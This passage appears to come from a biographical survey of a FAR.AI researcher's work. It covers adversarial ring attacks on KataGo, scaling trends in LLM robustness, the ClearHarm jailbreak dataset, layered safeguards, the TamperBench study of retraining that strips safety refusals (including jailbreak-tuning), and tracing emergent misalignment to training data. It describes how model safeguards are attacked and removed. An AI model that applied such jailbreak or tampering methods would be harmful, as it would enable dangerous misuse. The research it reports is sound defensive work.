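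The totals include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the team started from. An attacker who already has that adversary needs only the amount in the last column, which for the large ring is 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo. The transformer's total is as high as 467% because the transformer took little compute to train, not because the defence succeeded. Even in that case, the final stage of the attack used less compute than training the transformer did.

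Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A developer can therefore fix a known attack with much less compute than it takes to find one, which could be encouraging. But a developer who wants a robust program has to find the attacks first, and an attacker needs only one that the developer missed.

The defences made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. The original adversary did better against the undefended network at 10 million visits than any attack did against the adversarially trained networks at 65,536. With little search, the improvement is less clear. The bamboo-joint adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, less training than the original adversary took to learn to beat the undefended network.

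These results are good evidence that modest adversarial training isn't enough, but much weaker evidence about what a sustained effort could do. Ring positions made up well under 1% of KataGo's self-play games because Wu gave priority to its general strength. The nine-round experiment used much more adversarial play, but its victims trained for only 282 GPU-days in total. The training also made the program weaker. At 4,096 visits, the final victim lost 66% of games to the network it started from, although it remained clearly superhuman. Go has no trade-off between strength and robustness in principle, but one appeared in practice, at least with this method.

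Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely remaining cause. A program that only plays copies of itself can learn a way of judging groups that works in every game it plays but fails when a group forms a ring. They reached this view by elimination and did not test it by training a program another way. They acknowledge that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally.

The experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests a broader explanation for the weakness. Rings are rare when strong players of any kind face each other, and the lack of examples may be enough to cause it. The team's 19-by-19 networks learned from a million games between strong human players and used no self-play, yet the convolutional one lost most of its games from ring positions. The networks were small and roughly level with early versions of KataGo, so the comparison is imperfect.

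### Proposed remedies and KataGo since 2024

According to the paper, robust Go programs may be possible but will probably need significant design changes. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the accompanying FAR.AI post, lists Tseng first and comes closest to a public statement of his own views, though both the post and the paper present joint positions. The post also suggests that something in the game of Go itself may contribute to the weakness.

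Tseng and colleagues suggest several other approaches, which they did not test. One is to find attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them. In latent adversarial training, for example, the attacker disturbs the network's internal signals directly instead of searching for a sequence of moves that has the same effect. Another approach is to replace ordinary self-play with a population of different agents. In a method called PSRO, each new agent trains to beat a mixture of the earlier ones, which encourages strategies like the cyclic attack. A third is to let the program keep learning while people use it, so that attackers can't practise against a fixed version.

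KataGo has changed a lot since these experiments. A larger type of network came out in May 2024, but the team didn't attack it because their modified software couldn't run it. An April 2025 entry on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page mentions continuing work on blind spots in the official networks, but doesn't name rings. In October 2025, KataGo gained an experimental feature for people analysing games. If the program finds a move it had missed, it can use that finding when the user steps back to an earlier position. This is a small step towards a program that updates during use, but the feature is off by default and doesn't retrain the network.

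A still larger network followed in April 2026, and by August KataGo had released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses them, reports stronger analysis and "fewer misreads in complicated fights". Ordinary fights don't test how the networks do against an adversary trained specifically to beat them, and KataGo's release notes and training updates up to May 2026 include no results from such a test. Whether its newest networks can still be beaten with a ring is an open question.

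## Research on language models since 2024

All the research FAR.AI lists for Tseng after the June 2024 Go paper concerns language models. He is a co-author on these projects, not the lead author. Most of them test whether a model's safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. The most recent one traces a model's bad behaviour to its training data.

### Model size and adversarial training

Some larger models did worse on Repetitive Algebra, Tseng's 2022 contest entry, and the Go research had shown that great skill doesn't make a program robust. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, Howe, Zajac and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger language models are harder to attack. Earlier studies had found this trend in image recognition.

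The team used Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same way, so they differ mainly in size. The models ranged from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Each model learned to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. An automated attack then added a short string of text to make the model choose the wrong class. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified examples that the model misclassifies after the attack.

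Larger models tended to resist attacks better, but the trend was weak and noisy. Starting from a slightly different checkpoint of the same model could affect robustness as much as a tenfold difference in size. The 2024 version also reported that larger models gained more from adversarial training. In models with more than 100 million parameters, training on a weak attack gave strong protection against a much stronger one, which raised hopes that robustness would extend to new attacks as models grew.

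The later version, published at ICML in 2025 as *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, reports less optimistic results on both points. It adds a second model family, Qwen2.5, and extends adversarial training to the largest Pythia models. This training improved the robustness of large and small models about proportionally. Larger models needed fewer rounds of training but more computation to reach the same robustness. Training on the weak attack helped small models more than large ones against the strong attack, which still succeeded up to 75% of the time even against the small models.

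The finding that size alone does not reliably make undefended models robust has held up. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), by a different team, supports it. In tests on three sizes of Qwen2.5, larger models took more computation to attack, but their resistance did not improve correspondingly, and the benefit of size depended on the type of attack.

Adversarial training worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Howe and colleagues ran a new search for attacks against each defended model, which is a harder test than replaying old examples, but they kept the same search method. In Go, defences stopped fixed attacks but not new ones. When Howe and colleagues moved the added text from the end of the input to a point near the end, large models kept most of their protection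 and small ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model resisted reliably.

The later version also compares what attackers and defenders have to spend. Let $D$ be the computation spent on adversarial training and $A$ the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, the results roughly follow

$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s<1.$$

Doubling $D$ therefore multiplies $A$ by $2^s$, which is less than two, so an attacker can keep up without doubling their own compute. But adversarial training became more effective as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues. This is an extrapolation, and most of the evidence comes from classifiers and one kind of defence. Their early results on models that write open-ended answers looked similar.

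Tseng is the fifth of eight authors. According to the contribution statement, he joined in August 2024 and ran many of the evaluations, including the experiments on whether defences transfer to other attacks. He also followed up on failed runs, implemented the BEAST attack, and helped with infrastructure and software tests. Nikolaus Howe started the project and led the writing.

### Harder test requests and layered safeguards

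Chatbots need a different kind of test, because the worry is that someone will get them to help with something dangerous. Researchers usually measure techniques for doing this, called jailbreaks, with a standard set of harmful requests. The choice of requests affects the result. If a set includes borderline questions, a model may answer some without its safeguards having failed.

Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) built *ClearHarm*, a dataset of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, such as requests for help building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They judged existing datasets, including StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench, too easy because attacks more readily drew harmful answers to the requests in them. Because *ClearHarm* is small, it is better suited to comparing the most dangerous attacks than to covering every kind of misuse. Tseng is the third of the paper's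 four authors.

He also co-authored *STACK*, a July 2025 paper which found that several layers of safeguards around a language model can still have gaps.

### How well safety training survives retraining

All these attacks leave the model itself unchanged. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also tamper with it, usually by retraining it, and a small amount of retraining can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences but tested them in different ways, which greatly affects the results. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers introducing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful retraining, whereas the best result in tests by other researchers was several hundred steps.

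TamperBench is a shared set of attacks and tests for comparing such defences. Saad Hossain of the Critical ML Lab is the first author and Tseng is the second of 11. The team tested 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven of the nine types of tampering are deliberate attacks, and the other two are ordinary retraining on harmless text, which a well-meaning developer might do.

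The benchmark scores safety and usefulness together. For safety, the grader that comes with the StrongREJECT request set scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A refusal gets 0, and a specific, convincing answer gets a high score. For usefulness, the model answers MMLU-Pro exam questions, which cover 14 subjects and have up to ten options each.

For nearly every pairing of a model and an attack, the team tried 40 training configurations. Write $H(t)$ for the harmfulness score after configuration $t$, and $\Delta U(t)$ for the drop in the exam score. The result for that pairing is

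$$\max_t\,\{H(t) : \Delta U(t)\le 10\%\}.$$

A configuration counts only if the model's exam score doesn't fall too far, so one that reaches a harmfulness of 0.85 and loses 4% of the score qualifies, but one that reaches 0.95 and loses 30% doesn't. Without this limit, the search can favour models that comply with any request but have lost much of their ability. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59% to 18%, which would make the model much less useful to an attacker.

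Every model was vulnerable. The worst attack on each undefended model with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached a harmfulness of 0.86 to 0.90. Some form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to be susceptible to a particular jailbreak, was the most severe attack on 14 of the 21 models, though simpler retraining came close. Even retraining on harmless text weakened the safeguards.

Smaller models had lower harmfulness scores, mostly because their harmful answers were of lower quality. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84, although the two refused about equally often. Developers' own post-training was associated with slightly lower harmfulness after tampering in Qwen3 but slightly higher in Llama 3.

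Hossain and colleagues changed their conclusion about defences between versions of their paper. In February 2026 they named Triplet as possibly the best of five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Triplet trains a model to represent harmful prompts in similar ways internally, so that it can't produce detailed answers to them. In the later version of the paper, where Triplet appears as CRL, it lowered average harmfulness after harmless retraining from 0.35 to 0.26. It made no difference against deliberate attacks, after which the average was 0.85 with or without it.

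A defence called TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But before any tampering, the defended model scored about 18% on the exam, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. This was partly because the defended model often did not follow the required answer format, but it still scored only 24% with a grader that allowed for this.

The team then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Four of the defences scored within 0.04 of the undefended average on two of the models. Two others left the Llama models barely able to answer exam questions and still unsafe.

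Some of these failures are weaker evidence than others against the ideas behind the defences. The team mostly used each defence's default settings, and some of the methods were designed for weaker attacks. For one defence, CTRL, the same loss of ability occurred when the team trained on its data without its special cleaning method. The team also tuned two defences against a weaker attack that used shorter training and mostly harmless data. One of them, Booster, then cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 with every configuration of both defences.

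The scores also depend on StrongREJECT, one of the request sets that Hollinsworth and colleagues found easier to attack. Hossain and colleagues compared it with several alternatives and found that changes in its score had a correlation of 0.66 with changes in the score on a test of models' willingness to help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It therefore tracks these more serious risks fairly well.

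Early experiments with two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave similar or higher harmfulness scores, so the weakness is unlikely to be limited to small models. The benchmark results cover only defences that teach a model to refuse. Another approach is to filter dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model learns less of it and an attacker has less to recover.

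### Tracing behaviour to training data

When retraining makes a model worse, its developer needs to know which training examples caused the problem. Methods for finding them usually start from a single test example, such as one harmful answer, and estimate how much each training example contributed to it. These estimates tend to favour superficial matches. If an answer about revenge mentions privacy law, the method may pick out training examples about law.

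Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure each training example's contribution to a concept instead. Matthew Kowal of FAR.AI is the first author and Tseng is the fourth of nine. The method builds on influence functions, which estimate what would happen if one training example $z$ counted slightly more in training. Leaving aside the sign, the influence of $z$ on some measured behaviour $\phi$ is

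$$\nabla_\theta \phi^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z).$$

The last term is the direction in which $z$ pushes the model's parameters $\theta$, since $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the model's error on that example. The matrix $H$ describes how the error curves as the parameters change, and the formula uses it to correct the size and direction of the push. The first term is the direction that would change the behaviour. If the corrected push lines up with that direction, training on $z$ affects $\phi$ strongly.

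Normally, $\phi$ is the model's error on the exact words of a test answer. Concept Influence replaces it with

$$\phi = \mathbf{v}\cdot \mathbf{a}(x),$$

where $\mathbf{a}(x)$ is the list of numbers that represents a test input $x$ at one layer of the network, and $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction in that space which corresponds to a concept, such as "evil". Researchers can find such a direction with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal activity. The method still needs a test input, but it asks which training examples make the concept more active there, not which ones make particular words more likely.

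In the revenge example, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups of training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The full method is no faster than ordinary influence functions. The speedup of more than 20 times comes from Vector Filter, a shortcut that skips the parameter calculations and computes only $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}(z)$ for each training example. If $\mathbf{v}$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, an example represented by $(2,1)$ scores 2.0 and one represented by $(1,-1)$ scores −0.2, so the first is more likely to be responsible. Projection Difference, another shortcut, from earlier research on "persona vectors", subtracts the score of the answer the model would already have given, which helps isolate what the example would teach. Kowal and colleagues showed mathematically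 that both shortcuts are simplified versions of Concept Influence.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 1× |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 1× |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | 8.2× |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | 20.4× |

The times for the two slow methods leave out the costly step of computing the inverse of $H$, so the practical gap is larger.

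The team tested the rankings on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data starts behaving badly in general. They built four datasets, each half normal and half faulty. The faulty halves contained disturbing opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in maths problems. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were.

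Concept Influence did best across all four datasets. Training on only the 10 to 20% of examples with the highest scores could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the model's "evil" score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

The shortcuts did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice, but much worse when it did not. On the maths mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than ordinary influence functions. The original model doesn't associate a wrong sum with evil, even if training on many wrong sums changes how the model behaves elsewhere. The slower methods can detect this effect because they estimate how training changes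 the model.

The order changed on real data. The team trained a Qwen2 model on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2 to 3% of them toxic. Training on the full dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The safety gain was only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale because the full dataset did little harm to begin with.
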